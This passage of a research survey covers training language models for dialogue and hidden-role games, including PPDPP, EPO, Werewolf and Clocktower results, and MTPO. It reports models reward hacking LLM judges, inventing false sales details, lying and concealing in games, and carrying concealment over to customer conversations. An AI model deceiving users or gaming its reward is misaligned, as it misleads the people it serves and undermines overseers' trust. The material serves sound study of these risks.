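| Most successful prompting method | 56.9%, 5.7 turns | 80.8%, 4.7 turns | 65.5%, 3.9 turns |
| Planner after imitation | 66.5%, 5.6 turns | 73.1%, 5.2 turns | 79.6%, 3.4 turns |
| Planner after reinforcement learning | 61.2%, 5.6 turns | 84.6%, 4.6 turns | 84.1%, 3.0 turns |

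Reinforcement learning improved emotional support and tutoring. It reduced the number of deals but raised the average price score per deal from 0.34 after imitation to 0.55. In semi-competitive Deal or No Deal, by contrast, nearly all of GPT-3.5's gain came from reaching more deals. One prompting method also reached 0.55 per deal, but it closed fewer deals than the planner trained with reinforcement learning.

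The human labels contributed little, since a planner trained without the imitation step did almost as well on all three tasks. Some of the other differences are also small in absolute terms. In emotional support, for example, the lead over the best prompting method is 5 conversations out of 130.

In one published example, the judge counts a conversation as a success before the therapist has suggested any way to cope. The patient fears losing their job. Over three turns, the therapist acknowledges the distress, offers reassurance and promises that they will find ways to cope together. The patient calls this comforting, and the conversation ends. The scoring encourages such endings because "feels better" is enough to meet the threshold for success and extra turns are penalized.

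Deng and colleagues checked the ChatGPT judge against human labels on 50 dialogues per task, and it scored at least 93 out of 100 on F1, a measure of agreement. So ChatGPT can judge a transcript much as a person does, but that doesn't show that the simulated patient is realistic. In longer conversations, two annotators found the messages ChatGPT wrote as the user more natural than human ones in 36% of comparisons and less natural in 18%. They were judging the writing, and a real patient may write worse and be harder to console.

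Three other annotators compared finished dialogues and preferred PPDPP overall to each of three prompting methods, by margins from 27%–21% to 62%–4%. These annotators only read the dialogues and had no money or troubles of their own at stake.

### EPO: strategies in the planner's own words

A menu limits the planner to moves somebody has already listed. *EPO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the classifier with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that writes its own strategies, which the chat model can ignore. Each turn, the planner receives its side's goal, the conversation and its earlier strategies, then writes a strategy in ten words or fewer, such as "Create urgency and offer slight flexibility for the deal."

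EPO also changes how turns get credit. After a conversation, GPT-4o reads the transcript, the final goal score and the list of strategies, and marks the strategies that were critical to the result. Those get a reward of 1 and the rest 0. If $r_t$ is the reward on turn $t$ of a conversation with $T$ turns, the advantage is

$$A_t = \frac{R_t}{\max(R_1,\dots,R_T)}, \qquad R_t = \sum_{j=t}^{T} 0.99^{\,j-t}\, r_j$$

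Suppose GPT-4o marks the second and fourth of four strategies. The advantages are about 0.99, 1, 0.50 and 0.51. The first strategy gets almost full credit although GPT-4o did not mark it, which is justified only if it helped the later strategies succeed. No advantage is negative, so training never directly discourages a bad strategy. Because advantages are scaled within each conversation, a conversation that scored 3 out of 10 can count as much as one that scored 9.

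In iterative self-play, two copies of the planner each advise one side of a conversation, and a frozen GPT-4-Turbo writes what each side says. GPT-4o marks the strategies, the planner trains on them, and the new planner advises both sides in the next round.

#### Scores on social and physical tasks

The main test is SOTOPIA, a collection of role-played scenarios in which two characters have private goals, such as selling a car or persuading a friend to join a trip. GPT-4o scores how fully each character reached their goal, from 0 to 10. The physical tasks are WebShop, an online shop in which the model must buy a product that fits a description, and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Both are scored by program out of 100 here. GPT-4o acts on the planner's advice throughout:

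| Version | SOTOPIA, hard scenarios | SOTOPIA, all | WebShop | ALFWorld, new kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planner, prompted to reason first | 6.39 | 8.09 | 61.9 | 38.1 |
| PPDPP's method | 6.65 | 8.30 | – | – |
| EPO, untrained planner | 6.50 | 8.11 | – | – |
| EPO, imitation | 6.76 | 8.28 | 67.1 | 44.1 |
| EPO, reinforcement learning | 7.20 | 8.58 | 68.1 | 46.6 |
| EPO, with self-play | 7.78 | 8.84 | – | – |

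In the shopping and household tasks, most of the improvement came from imitation, and reinforcement learning added only 1 to 2.5 points. These tasks have no other player, so they provide no evidence about self-play.

In SOTOPIA, self-play added 0.58 points on the hard scenarios and 0.26 overall, with gains fading after the fifth round. Having GPT-4o mark strategies added less on the hard scenarios, 0.25 points. But during self-play, the partner's planner improved along with the model, and the model also trained on its own latest strategies instead of older ones written by GPT-4-Turbo. Liu and colleagues did not test fresh strategies with a fixed partner, so their results don't show how much each change contributed. They also report only one training run per version, and replacing GPT-4o with a smaller model to mark strategies changed the hard score by 0.16, so small differences between versions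 are weak evidence that one is better.

### Who is the partner?

Deng and colleagues describe PPDPP's simulations as self-play because ChatGPT speaks for both sides. But only one side has a planner that learns, so PPDPP trains against a fixed opponent. EPO's iterative rounds are self-play between planners, although the models that speak are frozen. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) uses "self-play" for a test setting, which it reports alongside main experiments in which the partner is always GPT-4o.

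EPO also shows a familiar weakness of self-play outside zero-sum games. Average goal scores were highest when both sides of a conversation had the trained planner. When only one side had it, that side sometimes did worse than its untrained partner, especially in bargaining and other competitive scenarios. Liu and colleagues suggest that the partner can infer the strategy from the messages and exploit it. Alternatively, the planner may have learned to make concessions that a copy of itself would return. Either way, the result is a drawback for anyone who wants advice on dealing with people who don't use the same planner.

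Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, dropped the separate planner. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model played both characters in SOTOPIA and learned by PPO from the scores GPT-5 gave at the end of each conversation. In 100 conversations between the trained model and the original, GPT-5 rated the trained model higher on goals, relationships and especially willingness to compromise.

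Training the speaker brings back the risk of damaged language, and Jiang and colleagues' models repeated their instructions or mixed languages. The researchers therefore began with supervised fine-tuning, used GPT-5 to check every turn for natural language and some sign of reasoning, and stopped training when too many turns failed. They report that without these measures, training collapsed into reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing the task.

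In one of their examples of social skill, a character proposes fried chicken tonight and promises a salad bar tomorrow. The conversation ends before tomorrow, so the character never has to keep the promise.

### The judge as a learned reward

Training can exploit an LLM judge's errors just as it can exploit a reward model's. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SOTOPIA-π*, measured this on the scenarios that EPO later used. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly, then had people score the results too:

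| Model in the conversation | GPT-4's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on GPT-4's ratings | 5.71 | 4.29 |
| GPT-4 itself | 5.89 | 5.25 |

The trained model had nearly caught up in GPT-4's scores, but was almost a point behind in people's scores. EPO's scores were not checked against human ratings, and GPT-4o both guided the training and graded the test.

A car sale that Liu and colleagues present as creative strategy illustrates the problem. The buyer wants to pay at most $4,600 and the seller wants at least $3,260. Advised by the trained planner, the seller mentions a recent maintenance check and other interested buyers, neither of which is in the scenario, and proposes $4,600. That price meets both targets, so a judge that scores whether goals are met has reason to rate the exchange well, even though the invented details would have misled a real buyer.

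Some of EPO's researchers have since worked on a remedy. In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 180 everyday scenarios whose outcome a program can check. In one, Maya asks Leo for help with a client pitch. Leo should review her slide if she can attend the pitch and present if she can't, but only Maya knows whether she can attend. After talking, both write down the plan separately. A program checks that the two plans match and fit the private facts, and an LLM judge checks that the conversation supports them. Across 13 models, of the conversations that a judge rated 8 or more out of 10 for reaching the goal, 36% failed this combined test.

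The training method also rewards useful questions. Each scenario has two versions with different correct plans. After each turn, the model outputs its current plan, and a program tests it in both versions. If the plan works in the version being used but not in the other, the turn receives a reward of up to 0.35. The method subtracts the same amount from the final turn's reward, which changes the timing of the credit but not the conversation's total.

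This raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 20.4% to 28.3% on the combined test, compared with 26.3% for GRPO. Most of the gain came from the half judged by an LLM. The share of plans that passed the program's check rose only from 49.6% to 52.9%. The model was trained with a frozen partner but did equally well when a copy of itself took the other role. In a small pilot, two expert annotators agreed with the program every time and with the LLM judge 82% of the time.

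### Simulated users and real ones

The reward depends on the simulated user as well as the judge, and the user's prompt often determines how hard the task is. *UP-NRPA* (2026) plans charity appeals by simulating how the conversation might continue, with a user prompted to start with little willingness to donate and to donate once convinced. For tutoring, *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (2025) has the model playing the student temporarily pretend to forget a translation it knows. A lesson then succeeds when the model stops pretending, which may have little to do with good teaching. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) lists bias, drifting behaviour and sensitivity to the prompt as known problems with simulated users.

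Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, built a simulated user with an explicit record of beliefs, desires, intentions and mood that changes under set rules during the conversation. They tested it as a seller, using offers and arguments of increasing strength. Sellers that were only prompted to play the role changed most sharply when the buyer accepted the full price. The new simulated seller softened gradually, which gives a planner more to learn from.

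CSTPO trains one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model both to choose a strategy and to write the message. At selected points in a conversation, it tries two strategies with two wordings each and continues the conversation to the end from each of the four messages. If two wordings of one strategy lead to results of 0.8 and 0.2, the strategy scores 0.5, their average, and the first wording gets credit for exceeding that average. With PPDPP, a good strategy that ChatGPT phrased badly can't be distinguished from a bad strategy.

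Ma and colleagues also reran PPDPP with GPT-5.5 as the speaker. The scores run from 0 to 1, with 100 test cases per task:

| Version | Emotional support | Charity appeal | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 0.601 | 0.450 | 0.484 |
| GPT-5.5 with PPDPP | 0.585 | 0.430 | 0.489 |
| Qwen before reinforcement learning | 0.582 | 0.420 | 0.440 |
| Qwen after CSTPO | 0.624 | 0.460 | 0.491 |

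PPDPP's planner greatly improved ChatGPT in 2023 but barely helped GPT-5.5. A strong chat model can apparently disagree at the right times without a planner choosing its moves from a list. CSTPO brought a much smaller model up to GPT-5.5's level, though the smaller model leads in the charity task by only one conversation.

Five graduate students compared the dialogues without knowing which system had produced them. They clearly favoured CSTPO in 13 of 27 comparisons with GPT-5.5 systems, and the GPT-5.5 system in three. As in the evaluation of PPDPP, the dialogues were between models. Ma and colleagues did not test CSTPO with real users. They say this is the next step, because success with a simulated user may not carry over to a person.

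## Hidden-role games: when winning rewards persuasion and deceit

In a hidden-role game, players talk freely, but the rules determine the winner, so training doesn't need an LLM judge. In Werewolf, the best-known example, a few players are secretly werewolves and know one another. The rest are villagers, who know only their own roles. Each night the werewolves kill someone, and each day the survivors discuss who the werewolves might be and vote to execute a player. The villagers win by executing every werewolf, and the werewolves win once they equal or outnumber the villagers.

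A werewolf who admits its role will usually be executed, so rewarding wins also rewards lying well. Villagers win by spotting the lies and persuading each other to execute the werewolves.

The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games does not cover Werewolf. The game is zero-sum between the two teams, but each team has several players with different information, and the villagers have to coordinate in public, where the werewolves can hear them. A team of copies of one model may coordinate through habits that other players do not share.

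### Three games for training and three for testing

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3 models on three hidden-role games:

- Werewolves, with two werewolves and four villagers. One villager, the Seer, checks a player's identity each night, and another, the Witch, can save one victim and poison one player.
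- Undercover, in which four players share a secret word and two hold a related one, such as "lawn mower" instead of "vacuum cleaner". Everyone describes their word without naming it, then votes someone out.
- Insider, in which four citizens find a secret word by asking yes/no questions and then try to identify the player who knew it all along.

They kept three other games for testing:

- Spyfall, in which three players share a secret location and question each other to find the spy who does not know it.
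- Resistance, in which two spies among five players try to join missions and sabotage them.
- Chameleon, in which four citizens give one-word clues to a secret word and a fifth player, who does not know it, tries to blend in. If the others catch the chameleon, it can still win by naming the word.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning. GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B played the three training games, and the Qwen models learned to imitate the winners' turns from 292 games.

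In the reinforcement learning stage, the model played one seat, frozen copies of the fine-tuned model filled the rest of its team, and Gemma-3-27B played the other side. For each update, the model played 36 deals, or starting positions, eight times each. GRPO compared the eight results for each deal, so a win counted for more in a deal the model usually lost. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.02 kept the policy close to the fine-tuned model.

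Neither the opponents nor the teammates changed during training, so the main results come from RLVR against a fixed opponent and not from self-play. The table shows how often each model beat Gemma when it controlled a whole team:

| Model | Trained games: before, after SFT, after reinforcement learning | Held-out games: before, after SFT, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29%, 49%, 81% | 20%, 33%, 37% |
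| Qwen3-4B | 33%, 57%, 81% | 39%, 40%, 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | 42%, 61%, 82% | 46%, 48%, 56% |

For Qwen3-4B, imitation accounted for about half of the improvement on the trained games. Giving the untrained model a strategy guide written by GPT-5 raised its win rate to only 42% on those games and 43% on the held-out ones.

The rise from 39% to 54% on held-out games is probably larger than a typical run would produce, because He and colleagues chose the version from update 180 for doing best on these same games. When they repeated the run, the held-out win rate reached 51% after 60 updates but fell to 38% by update 180, slightly below the fine-tuned model. Ten more runs with half as many games per update averaged 46% after 240 updates. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to add about 6 points on unfamiliar hidden-role games, with a lot of variation. In a wider test on 17 social games, Qwen3-4B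 rose to about GPT-4o's level, but most of that gain came from hidden-role games.

Longer training made the model more specialised. By update 240, the model from the main run won 86% of the trained games but only 45% of the held-out ones. As a spy in Resistance, it sabotaged 60% of its missions, down from 98% at update 180. In one game, a captured chameleon said it needed to eat some cheese and then gave its own clue as its guess.

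### Self-play learned as fast, then collapsed

He and colleagues also trained one policy to play both teams. After 40 updates, it won 68.6% of its matches against Gemma in the games used for training, compared with 68.1% for the main method, although it had never practised against Gemma. But near update 90 its messages began reaching the length limit, and restarting the run did not help. All 12 runs against the fixed opponent finished without collapsing.

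Werewolf self-play was also fragile when Jiang and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for every player. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%, but only with the safeguards against reward hacking that the researchers also used in SOTOPIA. One safeguard had GPT-5 check every message, so even here training relied on an LLM judge. The researchers point out that one team always wins, however badly both play. If both teams produce nonsense, training still reinforces the winners' nonsense. A team that produces nonsense usually loses to a competent fixed opponent, which may be why the runs against Gemma were more stable.

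The reward also discouraged werewolves from sacrificing themselves, a useful tactic, because players eliminated early received only 75% of their team's reward.

### Teams that win by repeating each other

Reinforcement learning mainly taught the Qwen3-4B villagers to vote together. The share of rounds in which all of them voted for the same player rose from 35% after fine-tuning to 64% at update 180. Every villager voted for a werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games of Werewolves, up from 15, and the villagers won 36 of those 37 games. The Seer also reported a night's finding in 63% of its speeches, up from 35%.

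Some of this coordination was crude. In one game, the Seer accused two players of trying to get Shirley eliminated. The other three villagers, including Shirley, repeated the accusation word for word, and all four then voted out a werewolf. Near-copies of earlier speeches rose from 19% to 52% of the model's speeches by update 120, and an LLM judge's rating of the model's believability fell from 6.5 to 5.5 out of 10. The KL penalty did not prevent the copying, probably because language models readily repeat text already in the conversation.

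Repetition helps copies of one model agree on a target, but human teammates might find it suspicious. He and colleagues did not test their models with people.

### Why a win can teach very little

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker results from training on wins and losses alone. The model played one seat in six games against fixed language models. In Werewolf, its win rate reached 88% at one point but ended at about 38%. In Avalon, a relative of Resistance, it rose from 23% to 39%, while in other games it hardly changed.

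The final result gives each player little information about its own choices. A villager can identify the werewolf and still lose because nobody listens, or vote badly and win because the others vote well. He and colleagues may have reduced this problem by fine-tuning on winning games first and by comparing repeated games that started from the same deal.

The model did improve steadily in one Avalon role, the Assassin. The Assassin is on the evil team, which can win at the end if the Assassin names the player who is secretly Merlin. When the model always played this role, it learned to say very little during the game and concentrate on the final guess. That guess decided many of these games, so the result was a much better measure of how well the model had chosen.

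For other roles, Zhang and colleagues rewarded narrower behaviours instead of the final result. They trained one player, who secretly sides with the werewolf, to draw the other players' votes onto an innocent person. All five models they tested improved at this, by 2 to 29 percentage points. In full games of six-player Werewolf, they rewarded a whole team for identifying roles and influencing votes, and its win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. That figure may partly reflect the weaknesses of opponents that never learned. With narrower rewards, the designers must also choose which behaviour to reward.

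### Sacrifices and traps in Blood on the Clocktower

Frontier models can already plan elaborate deceptions in these games without special training. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) reported in November on 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Werewolf. Each player has a special power, and the good team has to execute the Demon, who leads the evil team. Copies of one model played on the good team, and copies of another played on the evil team.

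OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the strongest player. It was about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released seven months earlier. That gap corresponds to winning 92% of games between the two.

In one game, Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good role that learns which players might be evil. An evil teammate whose power would still work after death suggested that the Demon accuse it. The good team executed the teammate, and another player's power then confirmed that the teammate had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player and survived until evil won. This is planning, since the evil team gave up a player on one day to gain trust on later ones.

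In another game, the good team included the Saint, whose execution makes that team lose at once. The good team, played by Opus 4.6, had correctly identified the Demon. An evil player, played by Opus 5.5, knew that she would become the new Demon if the old one died. She therefore joined the accusers, but on the condition that the village execute the supposed Saint next if the game continued after the Demon's execution. The Saint accepted, expecting the Demon's execution to end the game.

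Patel also finds that the models are still limited in long-range strategy and reasoning, as the good teams' mistakes in these two games illustrate. Opus 5.5 treated one successful accusation as lasting proof of innocence and did not see that the evil team might have sacrificed a player. The Saint agreed to a plan that would be fatal if someone else could take over as Demon. In both cases, the players drew a reasonable conclusion from the latest evidence but did not consider what their opponents could gain by producing it.

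These matches tested trained models without training them further. They show that a model can learn to deceive and plan without self-play on this game, but not which part of its training produced those abilities.

### Lies that the rules allow

Werewolf players agree to a game that involves lying, so a werewolf who claims to be the Seer is playing properly. The safety concern is that training changes the same weights the model later uses with customers. A habit of deceit that wins games could therefore also appear when a customer, who has not agreed to be lied to, asks about a product.

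Even without such training, models do not reliably follow rules on lying. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a game about sustainability in which agents announced their next action and could attack each other. When the rules did not permit lying, 44% of announcements still did not match the agent's next action. Permitting lying raised this to 65%, mostly because agents more often named one target and attacked another. They promised peace and then attacked only slightly more often. Some of the mismatches may have been changes of plan rather than lies.

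#### Training to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models for competitions in which no rule permits lying. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and were instructed to remain truthful. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose the one they preferred. The model then learned to imitate the winning version. A second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

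GPT-4o then checked the results for false claims. The table gives the figures for text feedback:

| Task | Model | Wins against the untrained model | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
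| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. People preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, so its gains extended beyond simulated customers.

El and Zou report a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which sounds more alarming than the absolute increase, from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. They also pair a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more election disinformation, but these figures come from different models, Llama and Qwen respectively. Models did not always win by lying. Qwen misrepresented products more often but gained almost nothing in sales, and Llama became more popular on social media while making fewer false claims.

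This experiment resembles RLHF more than self-play, because the training signal is an audience's choice between two texts. Rewarding whatever persuades a listener who cannot check the facts is dangerous with or without an opponent. The experiment shows deception on the task the model was trained for, so it does not show whether a model that learns to lie in a game will also lie in other conversations.

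#### From games to an assistant's answers

He and colleagues tested this directly with AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. In one, a salesperson knows that a product has a faulty zipper. GPT-6-Luna played the customer and judged how honest the assistant had been across 290 conversations:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Truthful | Concealed or evaded the truth | Stated something false |
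|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After SFT | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, 180 updates | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, 240 updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Game training did not make the model tell more outright lies, and reinforcement learning reduced them. But concealment rose by about as much as lying fell, and it also serves users badly, as when a customer gets an evasive answer about a faulty zipper. The small changes in truthful answers could be due to chance.

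The model's play changed in a similar way. After fine-tuning, 22% of its speeches as a hidden player accused someone it knew to be innocent, rising to 40% by update 240. False statements about the facts of the game fell from 13% to 7%, excluding Undercover, where describing the other word is part of the role. Other players can check a claim about who voted for whom more easily than they can disprove a suspicion. The model seems to have learned to mislead in ways that are harder to detect, and some of this tendency may have carried over to its conversations with customers.

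The result comes from one small model, which also trained as a villager, a role in which it gained from sharing information honestly. Training that rewarded only the hidden side might affect honesty more. The test conversations give the assistant a reason to hide something, so they do not show how the model would answer an ordinary question.

Studies of other kinds of training give more reason for caution. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models trained to exploit faulty tests in coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but not broadly harmful. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that a fine-tuning dataset with 1% harmful examples was enough to produce dishonest behaviour. Neither paper studied games in which all players have agreed to allow lying, and a model may learn to treat such games as separate from other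 situations.

Developers can also train models to be less deceptive. In *When Agents Collude* (2026), honesty training carried over to unfamiliar tests of strategic deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning over whole conversations to reduce deception.

### Learning to catch liars

Games that reward lying also reward noticing lies, and the second skill seems to generalise better. He and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B against Qwen3.8-27B, a model it had not met in training. Across all six games, the win rates were:

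| Team and opponent | After SFT | After 180 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Majority team, against Gemma | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority team, against Qwen3.8 | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden team, against Gemma | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden team, against Qwen3.8 | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The majority team, which has to find the hidden players, improved by about 16 points against both opponents. Some of this gain came from better coordination, but its votes also became more accurate, with the share cast for a hidden player rising from 47% to 64% in held-out games. The hidden team improved only against Gemma, so it had probably learned what Gemma would believe. That is reassuring about what this team learned, although training against a wider range of opponents might produce deceptions that work more generally.

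Zhang and colleagues measured detection more directly by asking a model to name the werewolves after each day's discussion. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) fell from 0.42 after the first day to 0.34 after the third. After training, it rose from 0.53 to 0.75 over the same days, so the model had learned to use evidence that had previously made its guesses worse.

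For frontier models, skill at detecting lies may matter more than skill at lying. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language summary of the Clocktower results, attributes the lead of OpenAI's models mainly to their play on the good team, where they were more sceptical of isolated evidence. It reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were almost equally good at playing evil.

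*Among us*, named after another hidden-role game, gives contrary evidence. Across 18 models, those trained with reinforcement learning were comparatively much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. The models also differed in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of game training. The paper also found that simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity could identify its deceptive statements without relying on other players to notice them, scoring over 95% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

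In self-play, the model plays both the liar and the villager, so one set of weights has to learn both skills. With a fixed opponent, developers could train only the villagers and let another model do the lying. They could also leave out the game and train models to identify hidden roles from transcripts, as Zhang and colleagues did, which never requires the model to deceive anyone.

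## Preference labels for whole conversations, and how they compare with self-play

In RLHF, a rater can read two complete conversations and choose the better one, rather than judging one reply at a time. Training can then reinforce an early turn because of how the conversation ended, much as self-play reinforces an early move in a game the model won. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) developed a way to train models on such comparisons.

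They argue that labels for single turns can mislead, because the value of a turn depends on what follows. When a chatbot knows too little to answer well, asking the user for details may be better than answering at once. But a rater cannot judge that question without seeing how the user responds and what the chatbot does with the information.

In the used-bicycle example, raters who compared the two replies side by side preferred the conciliatory one 70% of the time. Suppose they instead read both conversations through to the sale, judge on the seller's behalf, and prefer the sale at 80 to the sale at 60 in 90% of cases. The reward model then scores the firm conversation higher by $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2, and RLHF reinforces the firm reply, as self-play does.

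### Two conversations competing for one rater

Shani and colleagues' main method is called multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO). It uses a preference model, a network that reads two complete conversations and estimates the probability that a rater would prefer the first. The average over many conversations is $P(\pi \succ \pi')$, the chance that the rater prefers a conversation held by policy $\pi$ to one held by policy $\pi'$. The aim is to find

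$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

which is the policy that does best against its most successful rival. The two policies' chances always add up to 1, so the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games applies. At the Nash equilibrium both players use the same policy, and no other policy wins more than half of its comparisons with it. As in RLHF, a KL penalty also keeps the policy near a reference model, which shifts the equilibrium somewhat.

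Since both players use the same policy at equilibrium, MTPO trains the policy against itself:

1. From the same starting prompt, the current policy holds two separate conversations with a user.
2. The preference model compares the two complete conversations.
3. A second network estimates, at each turn, how likely the conversation is to win its comparison. These estimates give each turn its own advantage.
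4. The policy changes accordingly, and the improved policy holds the next pair of conversations.

In theory, each update sets the probability of reply $y$ in situation $x$ in proportion to

$$\mu(y|x)^{\alpha\eta}\;\pi_t(y|x)^{1-\alpha\eta}\;e^{\eta\,Q(x,y)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the reference model, $\pi_t$ the current policy, $\alpha$ the strength of the KL penalty and $\eta$ the step size. $Q(x,y)$ is the chance that the conversation wins its comparison if the policy gives reply $y$, minus the expected KL cost. If two replies have $Q$ values of 0.6 and 0.4 and $\eta$ is 1, the last factor raises the probability of the better reply relative to the other by about 22%. The rival conversation always starts from the original prompt, so a turn counts as good only if it leads to a better conversation than other openings would have.

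Shani and colleagues prove that this process reaches the equilibrium when the policy's probabilities fit in a table. Their version for language models leaves out one of the terms that limit how far each update can move the policy.

In these methods, "self-play" means that two copies of the policy compete for a rater's preference. The copies never talk to each other, and no game rules determine the winner. The guarantee therefore covers only the rater's opinion, and a policy can reach the equilibrium without helping the user if the rater cannot tell whether the user was helped.

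### A teacher, a student and an LLM judge

In the main test, Education Dialogue, a teacher talks with a student who prefers a certain way of learning, such as discussion or lectures. The teacher does not know this preference in advance. The researchers used Gemini Ultra to generate example conversations and trained small T5 models to imitate each role. They then continued training only the teacher, using reinforcement learning.

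Despite the paper's title, this experiment used no human feedback, because the preferences came from Gemini Ultra. Its instructions describe a good teacher as clear, enthusiastic and open to questions, listing these as "key elements other than whether the student was able to understand the topic".

For comparison, Shani and colleagues trained teachers on labels for single turns. In one baseline, the judge compared two possible replies by their likely effect on the whole conversation. In the other, the researchers continued the conversation from each reply to the end before the judge compared them. They also tested multi-turn RLHF, which fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to whole conversations and maximises its score.

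The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred the first method's conversations to the second's. The single-turn RLHF figures are for the first baseline, and the MTPO figures are for the best version of that method, which competes against a blend of the current policy and the reference model.

| Comparison | 770-million-parameter teacher | 3-billion-parameter teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn RLHF over imitation | 79.4% | 70.5% |
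| Multi-turn RLHF over imitation | 83.6% | 89.9% |
| MTPO over imitation | 91.4% | 95.9% |
| Multi-turn RLHF over single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO over multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

Whole-conversation labels helped both teachers, but they gave RLHF only a slight lead on the smaller one. Replacing the reward model with direct comparisons between conversations made a larger difference for that teacher.

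The second baseline shows that labels from completed conversations are not enough. According to a smaller judge, Flan-T5 XL, RLHF on these labels did no better than RLHF on the judge's guesses, winning 48.5% of comparisons. Shani and colleagues suggest that the labels go out of date because they describe how the conversation would continue under an earlier policy. Multi-turn RLHF beat both versions about 60% of the time.

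These results show that a model can learn to satisfy a judge over a conversation of ten or more turns. It is unclear whether the model also became a better teacher, because Gemini Ultra both supplied the training labels and graded the results, and nobody tested what the simulated student had learned.

### Selling cars with a true reward

A second task has a result that does not depend on taste. In Car Dealer, the model sells cars to a simulated customer and tries to get the highest price, which another language model reads from the finished conversation. Shani and colleagues converted prices into preferences, so that a conversation with a higher price was more likely to win. They could then compare training on preferences with training on the price itself:

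| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| The price itself, ordinary reinforcement learning | 58.4 |
| Comparisons computed from the price, MTPO | 57.1 |
| Reward model fitted to comparisons, RLHF | 53.2 |
| Preference model fitted to comparisons, MTPO | 58.6 |

The margins of error are 0.2 or 0.3. These results are the clearest evidence that preference training need not be short-sighted, because the dealer learned to bargain about as well from comparisons of finished conversations as from the price. The preferences here followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so a single score could represent them, and RLHF's lower score must have another cause. Shani and colleagues suggest that a model that compares two conversations may generalise better than one that scores each separately.

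Human raters would be less consistent than a formula based on price. The customer also stayed fixed, so the dealer may have learned that customer's habits, as models did against fixed opponents in Deal or No Deal.

### Preferences that go in a circle

MTPO builds on a single-turn method that Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. Their case for it starts from a weakness of reward models. Suppose three raters rank replies A, B and C as follows:

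| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

Three raters can each rank conversations A, B and C consistently, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model can't match these majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A. The best fit gives all three conversations the same score, which wrongly predicts an even split on every pair.

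A small change in opinion makes the problem worse. If 70% of a larger group prefer A to B, while two-thirds still prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A, A gets the highest Bradley–Terry score. Without a KL penalty, RLHF would then always choose A, even though two-thirds of raters prefer C to it. The Nash equilibrium chooses A and B about 31% of the time each and C about 38%, and no single reply beats that mixture in more than half of comparisons. Munos and colleagues argue that a mixture represents a divided population better than always giving one group's favourite.

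They tested the idea on summarising text, with PaLM 2 as judge. The policy competed against a blend of itself and the original imitation model. Plain self-play corresponds to a weight of zero on the imitation model, and a fixed opponent to a weight of one. The policy trained by plain self-play beat the one trained against the fixed opponent in 79% of comparisons. The best blend, with a weight of one-eighth on the imitation model, produced a policy that beat the plain self-play policy 59% of the time.

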